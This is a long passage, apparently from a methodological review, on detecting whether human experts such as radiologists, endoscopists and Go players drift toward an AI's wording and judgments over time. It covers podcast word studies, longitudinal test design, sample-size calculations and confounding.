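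Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied conversational podcasts about science and technology. They collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes, half of them from before 2022 and half from after, with equal numbers from each podcast. They took from earlier research 34 words that had become much more common in writing since ChatGPT, 20 of which occurred in the podcasts. They used synonyms for comparison, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve".

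The AI-associated words became about 23% more frequent on average (mean log ratio 0.210, p < 0.001). Their synonyms became about 3% more frequent, which was not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 AI-associated words increased in frequency, but only five did so significantly, including "surpass" and "align". "Delve" became 47% more common, but it was so rare to begin with that chance could explain the increase. "Realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common.

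The synonyms make it unlikely that the podcasters had simply become more formal. However, as Anderson and colleagues point out, speakers may say "align" more often because they are discussing whether AI systems are aligned with human values. The mix of speakers also changed. Although each podcast contributed equal numbers of episodes, Lex Fridman's interviews supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones. If he and his guests already used these words more than other speakers did, part of the rise would reflect longer episodes of one programme.

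Another objection is that the words were already becoming more common. Anderson and colleagues accept that many were, and that language models may have amplified a human trend. Their design can't test this because it compares only two periods, before and after.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, used monthly data to estimate ChatGPT's effect on spoken word use separately from existing trends. A later revision of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026, or 737,083 hours of speech. For each word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted average of words that ChatGPT does not favour, with weights chosen so that the average followed the word's frequency before ChatGPT's release. If "delve" had been rising by 5% a year before the release, its control would have risen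 by about as much. After the release, the control estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than its control 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The excess was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business, but only 9% in a general sample. In sports podcasts, the word was 7% below its control.

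Yakura and colleagues then scored 3,535 words by how much more often they appeared after GPT models had edited human texts. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more frequent relative to their controls after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly. Eight became less frequent, two of them clearly. The rise was weaker among words with lower scores, which a general change in vocabulary would not explain. They also repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, and found no upturn among the top words on average. A trend already under way therefore probably can't explain most of the rise.

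They also tried to exclude scripted episodes. Each episode needed at least two speakers who took turns, and a classifier had to judge the speech spontaneous. Three people had trained the classifier by rating recordings for hesitations, repetitions and corrections, and it was right about 90% of the time on recordings it had not seen. Some scripted episodes will still have passed these checks. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted, they would need to contain "delve" 5.4 times as often as before to raise the total by 44% on their own. "Delves" rose 28-fold in biomedical abstracts, so scripts could account for at least part of the effect.

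An experiment by the same team avoids the problem. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

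This is the clearest evidence that an AI's wording can carry over into unaided speech. It covers only a few minutes, though, and choosing "mug" over "cup" has no consequences for the speaker. People also often pick up words from one another in conversation, and Yakura and colleagues describe the two effects as similar in size.

The podcast data also show that tracking a few telltale words for years can mislead. The excess of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and the word later fell to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts. By then, many people knew it as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their controls. If radiologists had merely learned to avoid "delve", a hospital that tracked only that word might wrongly conclude that they had drifted toward AI and back again.

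### Texts that could show drift in a reviewer

The podcast studies compare large groups of speakers whose use of AI is unknown. According to Anderson and colleagues, a stronger causal claim would require following the same people over time, recording how much AI language they encounter and tracking how their word choice changes. A hospital or journal can do this more easily than someone who collects podcasts, because it knows its reviewers and can arrange how they write.

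The simplest arrangement is to have reviewers explain a set of cases in a supervised room, on computers without internet access or writing aids. This excludes almost all AI text, but it takes time, and reviewers may write more carefully than they do at work.

Radiologists already dictate many of their reports. If a hospital keeps the recordings, researchers can check for the pauses and corrections that Yakura and colleagues used to recognise spontaneous speech. They should transcribe all the recordings with the same version of one program, because in the hospital's old transcripts a software update could look like a change in how the radiologists speak. Yakura and colleagues transcribed their recordings this way after they noticed that "um" had become unusually common in YouTube transcripts from May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software.

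A keystroke log of a typed report records each key press, deletion and paste. A paragraph that appears all at once came from somewhere else, while one the reviewer composed usually shows pauses and revisions. The log can't rule out that a reviewer retyped an AI's text from her phone, so it works best with supervision.

Texts from before the reviewer's exposure to AI are just as important, because some people already used marker words such as "notably" often. The researchers can measure how her language has changed since then and compare that change with the change in colleagues who have not used the AI. Without colleagues for comparison, a reviewer whose English improves might seem to drift. Holzwarth and colleagues found that scientists in countries without an English-speaking majority used the marker words much less than native speakers before 2023 and about equally often by 2025. AI editing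 is the likely cause, but a language course could change a reviewer's word use in the same direction.

To choose which words to track, researchers can adapt Yakura and colleagues' scoring method by having the reference model polish a hospital's old reports and noting which words it adds. They should draw up the list before looking at the new reports and keep it fixed. They should leave out the names of diseases and findings, since these depend on the patients.

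### Wording and verdict

Even a perfect measurement of style would not show whether a reviewer judges as the AI does. A radiologist might pick up "notably" and "meticulous" from the software's reports and still call back patients that it would clear. Or she might come to overlook the same cancers as the software while dictating in the style she used ten years ago. Stylometry would not detect the second case, which is much more dangerous for the hospital.

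Comparing the scores of AI-written and human reviews doesn't settle the question either. In Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026, reported in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4 and human ones about 4.1. Pangram believes the difference came from the AI's leniency, but reviewers who hand over their work may also differ from those who don't. Both results concern reviewers who had access to AI, so neither measures how they would judge without it.

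Researchers therefore have to code the reasons separately. Two people read each report without knowing its date or the AI's answer, and list the findings the reviewer relied on and the conclusion the reviewer drew from each. For a mammogram, these might be "cluster of calcifications, suspicious" and "asymmetry, harmless". They do the same for the reference model's explanation. Someone else can first rewrite all the texts as plain notes so that AI-sounding phrases don't influence the coders.

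Suppose a radiologist and the AI both recall the same 20 patients for further tests. In the first year, they rely on the same main finding in 8 of those cases. Three years later, on a matched set of 20, they do so in 15. Comparing their verdicts would show no change, because they agree in all 40 cases, and her vocabulary may not have changed either. The coded reasons would show that she now relies on much the same findings as the AI, which may make her more likely to miss a cancer where those findings are absent.

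## Repeating the same blind test over months and years

If reviewers agree with the AI more on a later blind test than on an earlier one, that is evidence of drift only if little else about the tests has changed. Over three years, for example, some radiologists leave, the hospital buys new scanners, the vendor updates the software, and the radiologists who stay may remember scans they have already read. A longitudinal protocol, a plan for testing the same people repeatedly, has to keep these changes from being mistaken for a change in judgment.

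### Waves before and after the software arrives

Suppose several hospitals are about to introduce the same mammography software and want to know whether their radiologists drift toward it. They plan six waves of testing. Two take place before the software arrives, six months apart, and four take place 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after it arrives. In each wave, every radiologist reads 70 films with the software off. Twenty are anchor cases, which return in every wave. The other 50 are new in each wave and come from the hospitals' own past work, old enough that follow-up has shown who had cancer.

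The baseline test has to come before reviewers have any exposure to the AI, including the vendor's demonstrations and training sessions. Two rounds of baseline testing are better than one because they show whether agreement with the AI was already rising. If agreement rose from 72% to 74% in the six months before the software arrived, a rise to 76% in the next six months would only continue the old trend.

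A short practice round before the first wave is also useful. Suppose a radiologist agrees with the AI on 74% of cases, but she is new to the test form and enters the opposite of what she means 5% of the time. Her recorded agreement is 0.95 × 74% + 0.05 × 26% = 71.6%. Once she knows the form, it rises to 74%, which looks like drift toward the AI even though her opinions haven't changed.

Researchers should fix the test dates in advance, because a round held soon after a widely discussed missed cancer would find radiologists unusually cautious. They should also withhold the results until the last round is over. Telling a radiologist after each round which cancers she missed would train her, and that training could bring her judgments closer to those of any accurate AI.

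### Anchor cases, fresh cases and washout

The 20 anchor films protect against a changing case mix because they are equally hard every time. As the earlier example of complicated referrals showed, a larger share of hard cases can raise error consistency (κ) even when nobody's judgment has changed.

Reviewers may remember the repeated cases. A radiologist who recognises a film may repeat her old answer, which hides drift, or she may have since heard how the patient fared. Fresh cases avoid this problem, but their mix may change from one round to the next. If agreement with the AI rises on both the repeated and the fresh cases, neither memory nor case mix is a likely explanation. If it rises only on the fresh cases, the researchers should check whether those cases have become easier or harder, and whether radiologists are repeating remembered answers on the others.

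Researchers usually limit the effect of memory with a washout, a minimum time between two readings of the same case. Agarwal and colleagues required two weeks. Waves six months apart give a washout about 13 times as long. A radiologist can forget a film in two weeks while her skill stays much the same. Over six months she forgets more but also gains experience, so a long washout cannot isolate the effect of the AI.

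However long the washout, a radiologist may still remember a striking film. After she has recorded her answer, researchers can ask whether she has seen the film before. If she says yes as often for new films as for anchors, she probably isn't recognising the anchors. Researchers can also reserve a second set of anchors for the first and last waves, which are more than three years apart.

Researchers also choose whether to include a washout from the AI itself before each wave. If radiologists stop using the software for two months beforehand, the test measures any drift that lasts without it. If they read the test films unaided but keep using the software on other patients as usual, the test measures their unaided judgment during normal use of the software. Hospitals that intend to keep the software need the second measurement most. Whichever option researchers choose, every wave should follow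 it.

### Expert standards can move on their own

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a single anchor case to test how steady scientists' opinions are. They had 63 researchers from six Duke University departments rate seven research ideas in each of two waves, a median of 23 days apart. Six ideas in each wave came from an AI. The seventh, the anchor, came from a recent human-written paper in the participant's field and was repeated in the second wave without warning.

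The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. Individuals' ratings were much less steady than the average suggests. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone repeats their rating exactly, was 0.59. The researchers calculated that one person's rating has to move by about 4.4 points before anyone can be confident that the person's opinion has really changed. Repeat ratings agreed moderately well on an idea's originality (weighted κ of 0.60) but poorly on its clarity (0.28).

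The number of days between ratings, the order of the ideas and the participant's seniority did not explain the changes. The weight scientists gave each criterion stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have become familiar with the form, read new work or reconsidered. They also suggest that the AI-generated ideas may have changed what participants compared the human idea with. The study is therefore good evidence that experts are inconsistent but weaker evidence that their standards move together, and it does not prove that such a movement would happen without AI.

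Even a small shift common to all the ratings could be mistaken for drift toward the AI. If an AI gives ideas an average of 7 and scientists start at 5.5, a rise of 0.44 points brings them closer to the AI whatever caused it. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tuned an AI to the first wave's ratings and had it choose the ideas for the second. The apparent improvement from its choices disappeared when they adjusted for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

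Researchers studying drift cannot make the same correction, because reviewers who drift will also drift on the anchor cases. Subtracting the change on anchors would remove the drift along with the error. Researchers instead need to know how much reviewers without exposure to the AI changed over the same period. One anchor per person is also too few. In the Duke study, the chance variation in a person's change on one idea was about 2.2 points. If this variation were independent from case to case, averaging over 20 anchors would reduce it to about 0.5 points.

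### A frozen model beside the current one

The reference model is the software version the hospitals had at the start. Researchers should also run the version in use at each wave, because radiologists have to catch that version's mistakes. The invented figures below show agreement on the anchor cases.

| | 2026 version | 2029 version |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' judgments from 2026 | 74% | 79% |
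| Radiologists' judgments from 2029 | 75% | 80% |

A hospital that compared its radiologists with whatever software it had at the time would see agreement rise from 74% to 80%. But the radiologists' agreement with each version rose by only one percentage point, and the other five points come from the software update.

The frozen 2026 model can also miss drift toward a newer version, which may occur among radiologists who have worked with that version since 2027. Suppose that by 2029 their agreement with the 2026 version had risen one point, to 75%, while their agreement with the 2029 version had risen five points, to 84%. The frozen model would show only the one-point rise. It is safest to keep a copy of every version and compare each one with the judgments from every wave.

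If a company retires a model that it offers only online, researchers can no longer run it on new cases. To prepare for this, they can choose the cases for all six waves at the start and store the model's answers, although the last films will then be several years old when radiologists read them. The hospitals also have to keep the anchor films out of the vendor's training data, or a later version may do unusually well on those films because it was trained on them.

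### Exposure logs, departures and a pre-registered outcome

An exposure log records how many films each radiologist read with the software on, which version she used, whether its marks were visible before she decided, and when she last used it. The date the hospital introduced the software doesn't provide these details. The log should also cover other AI tools, since a radiologist may show difficult images to a chatbot. Researchers can then check whether the unaided judgments of radiologists who used the software more also moved further toward the software's. They still need to ask why some used it more, because enthusiastic users may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

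Reviewers' average agreement with the AI can change when some of them leave, even if nobody's judgment changes. If half of a group of 100 radiologists agree with the AI on 70% of cases and the other half on 78%, the average is 74%. If 25 radiologists from the 70% group retire, the average rises to 75.3%. Researchers should therefore compare each radiologist with her own earlier results, as the Go studies did with players, and report the earlier results of those who left. This comparison can still mislead if the radiologists who leave were drifting more or less than the rest.

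Finally, the researchers should pre-register their main outcome by recording it publicly before they collect the data, as Agarwal and colleagues did for their radiology experiment. The main outcome in a drift study could be the change in error consistency with the 2026 version, on fresh cases, between the second baseline and month 36. The researchers should also state what size of change would matter and how they will handle dropouts. Otherwise, they could try raw agreement, κ, several model versions and a dozen subgroups, and report whichever changed. With 20 independent measures and no real change, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 64%.

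### How many judgments a wave needs

Small changes in agreement take many cases to detect. For two independent sets of judgments, the number needed in each wave is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the agreement rates in the two waves. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as 80% power. For a rise from 74% to 78%,

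n = 7.84 × (0.1924 + 0.1716) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,780.

One radiologist's judgments are correlated, because some radiologists agree with the AI more than others do. If each radiologist reads m cases, and agreement with the AI on any two of those cases has correlation ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 cases each and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Each wave then needs about 3,530 judgments, which requires 71 radiologists. If 15% of them leave each year, the study has to start with about 116 to have 71 left after three years.

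Giving each of the 71 radiologists a different random selection of fresh films avoids most of the error that arises because agreement varies from film to film. Giving them all the same 50 films would be more convenient, but if agreement has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across films, the difference between two random sets of 50 will have a standard error of 4 points, as large as the change researchers are looking for. Adding radiologists would not reduce this error.

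Anchor cases can be more efficient because each radiologist judges the same film twice. Suppose that, between two waves, 12% of a radiologist's answers change from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it and 8% change the other way. The net rise is again 4 points, but detecting it takes only about 970 pairs of judgments, before allowing for differences between radiologists. The reduction depends on how consistently each radiologist judges the same film. If her two answers differed as often as those of two unrelated readers, she would need to read as many anchor cases as fresh ones.

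The outcome that matters most to the hospital is how often radiologists are right when the AI is wrong. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in this rate, researchers need about 290 judgments per wave on cases the AI got wrong, again before allowing for differences between radiologists. If the AI is wrong on 10% of the test cases, each wave needs about 2,900 judgments in total. If it is wrong on half of them, as in the enriched sets described earlier, about 580 are enough.

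### Credit ratings that moved toward the AI

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to this design in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* They report two main studies and four supplementary ones, each with three sessions. Participants estimated a company's credit rating, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their estimate. Their initial, unaided estimates became more similar to the AI's advice over time.

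The article's abstract gives the direction of this change but not its size. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, an earlier conference paper by the same team (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022), gives figures for two experiments with the same structure, although the data may not be the same. The participants were MBA students and final-year business students in South Korea, 122 in one experiment and 135 in the other. Each rated 30 anonymous companies on a 20-step scale over about two months, ten per session, with five days between sessions. They were paid 15,000 won (about $14) for taking part and could earn 50,000 to 100,000 won for good performance.

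After each session, the students learned how well they had done overall, but not whether they had been right about a particular company. According to the team's summary of the later article, *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), participants saw how accurate both they and the AI had been. They could therefore learn that the AI was more accurate than they were, which is a reason to imitate it, and that they had room to improve.

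In the first experiment, the gap between a student's initial estimate and the AI's advice shrank by 0.039 steps with each company the student rated. In the second, students also saw the company's rating from the previous year before estimating, and the gap grew by 0.082 steps per company. Lee and colleagues conclude that the extra information held back the movement toward the AI.

Besides these slopes, the statistical model has large separate terms for the sessions, which the paper doesn't define. They may stand for the second and third sessions, which would fit the rise in accuracy that the team reports. If so, the average gap fell between the first and third sessions by about 1.1 steps in the first experiment and about 2.0 in the second. That would mean students moved toward the AI in both experiments, and moved further when they had last year's rating.

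For about half of the students, the AI also learned from the users' initial estimates, and the published figures combine these students with the rest. Some of the convergence may therefore have come from the AI moving toward the users, which a frozen reference model would have ruled out.

Learning is the most serious rival explanation. The students and the AI had the same 18 facts about each company, such as its assets and annual sales, and the AI's typical error was 2.5 steps. Suppose practice reduces a student's typical error from 5 steps to 4. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated and follow bell curves, the average gap between her and the AI falls from about 4.5 steps to 3.8 without any copying. *The Confidence Equation* reports that accuracy rose steadily from session to session. All the students in the 2022 experiments received AI advice, so the experiments can't show how much they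 would have improved through practice and feedback alone.

In the supplementary studies, full-time employees behaved in broadly the same way as the other participants. People still held on to their first impressions when the advice came from a person instead of an AI, if anything slightly more. The six studies make it plausible that unaided estimates approach an AI's within weeks, but a shrinking gap does not show whether the participants also took on the AI's errors.

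### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier as an example of skill loss followed much more experienced people: 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews this work by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. In late 2021, four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video. From then on, they used the software for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

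The share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The second period included more men, which should have raised the detection rate because adenomas are more common in men. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

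Zhou's main concern is that the patients may still have differed in other ways, since it is unclear whether those who had an unaided colonoscopy after the software arrived were selected purely by chance. The study also did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, and it had too few cases to follow each endoscopist separately. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes evidence from such single before-and-after comparisons as a "signal" that needs further testing. Budzyń and his coauthors largely agree. In a reply published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for controlled trials that examine changes over time.

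Even if the software caused the whole decline, the study could not show whether the endoscopists had become more like it, because it measured only what they found, not whether the software would have found or missed the same growths. Suppose the software would miss 10 of 100 growths, and an endoscopist misses 20 before she starts using it and 30 afterwards. Those totals don't show whether she now misses more of the growths that the software would miss.

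| | Before | After: she shares the AI's misses | After: she waits for its marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growths she misses | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Growths that both miss | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of the AI's misses that she finds | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

In the middle column, she has come to overlook what the software overlooks. In the last column, she has grown used to waiting for the software's marks, so when it is off she misses growths it would have marked. Her detection rate is the same in both columns, but only the middle one shows drift toward AI. The explanation in the last column is quite plausible. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on.

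To tell these apart, researchers would need recordings of the unaided colonoscopies, a frozen version of the software to run on them, and a second examination to find growths that both the endoscopist and the software had missed. Even then, the software could analyze only the parts of the bowel that the endoscopist had captured on camera.

In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The endoscopists worked unaided at first, then with AI software, and then unaided again after it was removed. To measure detection, the researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

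| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with the software on. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group's final rate of 36.3% was higher than its starting rate, but almost none of that gain remained once the analysis allowed for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03). Three members of this group, all with below-average rates at the start, performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. The group's patients had changed too. The share with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists found fewer polyps, fell from 25.8% to 15.1%. A comparison of the raw percentages alone might therefore have led readers to conclude that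 the software had taught the endoscopists to find more polyps.

The trial is weaker evidence against skill loss than its conclusion suggests. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35% with 80% power. The formula above gives about 1,370, so a single group of 688 would detect such a change only about half the time. The less experienced group performed only 476 in the last phase. The confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

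Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish result to timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of skill might therefore fade once endoscopists stop using the AI, although differences between the endoscopists or the software could also explain the results. Exposure logs also matter, because endoscopists in the same trial can use the software differently. In Pedersen's trial, two kept it on for the whole examination, while the others switched it on only while withdrawing the instrument.

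A third study ran for three years at a single centre. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a commentary on this work by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline across more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved further, and the others stayed about the same. Some of the researchers had developed the software. Pedersen and colleagues caution that people may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

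All three colonoscopy studies measured skill rather than how closely judgments resembled the AI's. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* followed the same five radiologists as they read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. The acceptability of the AI's draft reports rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, but the radiologists could see those drafts, so the rise may reflect growing reliance on them. None of these studies compared professional reviewers' unaided judgments over several years with AI answers they had not seen. The Go records come closest, but they cover players choosing moves, not reviewers checking an AI's work.

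## Ruling out shared training and common evidence

A hospital that finds a rise in agreement still has to show that its software caused the rise. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The radiologists' unaided agreement with the software rose.
2. It rose by more than their accuracy explains.
3. It rose most among those who used the software most.
4. Nothing else that affects agreement changed along with their use of it.
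5. So the software caused the rise.

A careful blind test can give strong evidence that reviewers' agreement with the AI rose and that accuracy doesn't explain the rise, but it gives much weaker evidence that nothing else changed along with use of the software.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even the rise may not be real if the hospital uses baseline scores to decide who gets the software. Suppose 100 radiologists all have a true agreement rate of 74%. On a test of 70 films, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the lowest quarter will average about 67%. If the hospital gives those 25 the software because they seem to need it most, they will average about 74% on the next test even if the software has no effect.

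Correcting for accuracy doesn't rule out common evidence. If a new guideline wrongly classes a pattern of calcium deposits as harmless, and both radiologists and software developers adopt it, the radiologists and the software will miss the same cancers. Error consistency (κ) will rise even though no radiologist learned anything from the software.

Shared training can have the same effect. Developers often train software on public collections of labelled images, which radiologists may also use for practice. If a collection labels some cancers as harmless cysts, a radiologist who starts practising with it may pick up the same mistakes as software trained on it.

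A link between exposure and agreement may come from selection. Radiologists who already judge as the software does may find it more convincing and use it more. For example, heavy users might agree with it on 80% of films and light users on 72%. If the figures were 78% and 70% before the software arrived, both groups rose by two points and heavy use made no difference. Comparing each radiologist with her own baseline accounts for this initial gap, but not for groups that were already changing at different speeds. A radiologist who follows new research closely may both use the software more and adopt new criteria sooner.

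The influence may also run from the reviewers to the AI. If the vendor trained the software on the hospital's old reports, high agreement at the start shows only that the software learned from the radiologists. Freezing the reference model prevents it from learning more from them. But if most of the training reports came from three senior radiologists, younger colleagues who learn from those three will come to judge more like them, and therefore more like the software. The longer these colleagues work at the hospital, the more they will also have used the software, so agreement will rise with exposure even if the software has no influence.

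To check for this, researchers can ask the vendor whose judgments it used to train the software. They can then measure whether the younger radiologists have also moved toward the seniors' old reports on cases where those reports disagree with the software. The problem is smaller if the developers trained the software on biopsy results instead of radiologists' opinions.

### Why usage records cannot settle the question

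Social scientists face a similar difficulty when they ask whether people influence their friends or neighbours. Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, because they respond to the group's makeup, or because they have similar backgrounds and circumstances. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) called this difficulty the reflection problem, because someone who knows nothing about mirrors can't tell whether a person causes the mirror image to move or the image causes the person to move.

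A simplified version of his model shows why data on groups are often not enough. Let y_i be radiologist i's agreement with the software and x_i her hours of use, and let ȳ and x̄ be the averages for her department. Suppose

y_i = a + bȳ + cx̄ + dx_i.

Here d is the effect of her own use, b is the influence of her colleagues' judgments, and c covers anything else that goes with a department's average use. Averaging over the department and solving for ȳ gives

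ȳ = [a + (c + d)x̄] / (1 − b),

so that

y_i = a/(1 − b) + [(bd + c)/(1 − b)]x̄ + dx_i.

We can estimate the coefficients on x̄ and x_i from the data, but we can't separate b from c. The coefficient on x̄ equals d if b is 0.5 and c is 0, but also if b is 0 and c equals d. In the first case, radiologists pass on the software's habits to one another. In the second, they don't, and departments that use the software heavily may simply have newer scanners.

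In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2011) examined the same problem for people who choose their own contacts. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. If a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and how they later behave, a friend's past behaviour will predict a person's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Adjusting for the person's own past behaviour doesn't generally solve this.

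Radiologists who can choose between AI tools present the same problem. One who is becoming more cautious about dense tissue may choose the more cautious of two programs. Her judgments would then move toward that program's over the next year even if it had no influence on her, and her usage log and test scores would look the same either way. To tell whether the program influenced her, researchers need to measure the trait behind her choice, unless something other than her preferences determined which program she used.

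### Comparison with reviewers who have not used the AI

Suppose half of the radiologists in several hospitals start using the software and the other half do not. Over three years, agreement with the frozen model rises from 74% to 82% among users and from 73% to 77% among the others. New guidelines and ordinary experience affect both groups, so the unexposed group's rise of four points is an estimate of what would have happened to the users without the software. That leaves

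(82 − 74) − (77 − 73) = 4 points.

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the one-point gap at the start, and any change that affects both equally. It depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the software. If the users are mostly younger radiologists who adopt guidelines sooner, their agreement might have risen by six points anyway, in which case the software's effect would be two points instead of four.

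Baseline tests help because if the groups' trends already differed before the software arrived, they probably would have continued to differ. But two tests six months apart can reveal only a large difference in trends, and no baseline test can rule out a later guideline that affects one group more.

The comparison also needs a larger sample. Detecting a four-point difference between two groups' changes takes about 3,500 judgments per group in each wave, twice as many as detecting a four-point rise in a single group. This figure again does not allow for the similarity of one radiologist's judgments. Researchers should apply the same subtraction to κ and to the share of the AI's errors that reviewers get right, because users may simply have become more accurate than non-users.

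Another assumption is that the unexposed group is really unexposed. Radiologists discuss difficult films and read one another's reports, so they can pick up the software's habits from colleagues. Suppose using the software raises a radiologist's agreement by four points directly, and everyone also takes on half of the department's average rise, R. With half of the department using the software,

R = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × R,

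so R is 4. Users rise by 4 + 2 = 6 points and the others by 2. If a new guideline adds two points for everyone, the totals are 8 and 4, exactly as in the example. The subtraction still gives four points, but the software is responsible for six of the users' eight points and for two of the others' four.

Researchers can check whether users influence their non-user colleagues by adding radiologists from hospitals where nobody has the software. Suppose agreement with the software rises by four points among non-users who work beside users, but by only two points at the added hospitals. The non-users may have picked up the extra two points from their colleagues. But hospitals without the software may differ in many other ways.

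Assigning the software at random is the best protection against selection. A hospital group that can't install it everywhere at once can randomize the order and test all its radiologists throughout the rollout. The hospitals still waiting are the comparison group, and each later installation gives researchers another chance to see whether agreement with the AI rises after the software arrives.

### Go players with and without engines

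South Korea's military service nearly cut some professional Go players off from engines, although access was not randomly assigned. Men there must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players who are serving spend most of their time on base and can enter at most one tournament a month. They have little time to study and no computer powerful enough to run an engine well. In an appendix to their study of the Human-AI Gap, Shin and colleagues compared players who were serving when the engines appeared, and had no access for at least six months, with players who were not serving.

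They used each player's average gap over the first 50 moves in each month and fitted

Δ_it = α_i + τ_t + β × access_i × after_t + ε_it.

As in their main analysis, α_i is the player's usual level and τ_t is the trend common to all players. The variable access_i is 1 for players who were not serving, and after_t is 1 for months after the release. The coefficient β is therefore the additional change among players with access, and a negative value means that their moves improved more than those of players without it.

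| Months counted as "after" | β, in points of win probability | Standard error | Monthly averages in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AlphaGo's moves available (March 2016 to October 2017) | −0.076 | 0.133 | 3,026 |
| Open-source engines available (October 2017 to March 2020) | −0.278 | 0.094 | 3,435 |
| Both periods together | −0.157 | 0.099 | 4,887 |

Once open-source engines were available, players with access improved by 0.28 points more than the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.46. A worldwide trend in how professionals play would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) also estimated the trend separately for each group. Among serving players, April 2018 was the only month with a significant change.

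That flat line is weaker evidence than it looks. Shin and colleagues do not give the number of serving players, and the 3,435 monthly averages cover both groups. A small group that plays at most one tournament a month could improve noticeably even if few months reached statistical significance, so the estimated difference between the groups is more informative.

The groups also differ in ways other than access to engines. The serving players were all men in their twenties or younger, while the others included women and older players. Soldiers practise less, face fewer strong opponents and miss group study sessions. Shin and colleagues tested whether service itself affects play by comparing players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, with those who did not. The difference of 0.081 points (standard error 0.090) was not significant, but the margin of error is about 0.18 points either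 way, nearly two-thirds of the effect they attribute to the engines. Service may therefore account for part of that effect.

Isolation on a base limits what serving players can learn from colleagues who have studied with an engine, so the comparison hides less of the effect. However, the estimate combines what players learned directly from engines with what they learned from other players.

Other comparisons have to rely on groups that differ only in how much they probably used engines. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) divided professional players at the median age of about 27 and expected the younger half to use engines more. They analysed the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games played by 1,241 players from 2015 to 2019. The *Strategic Management Journal* published the study in 2025.

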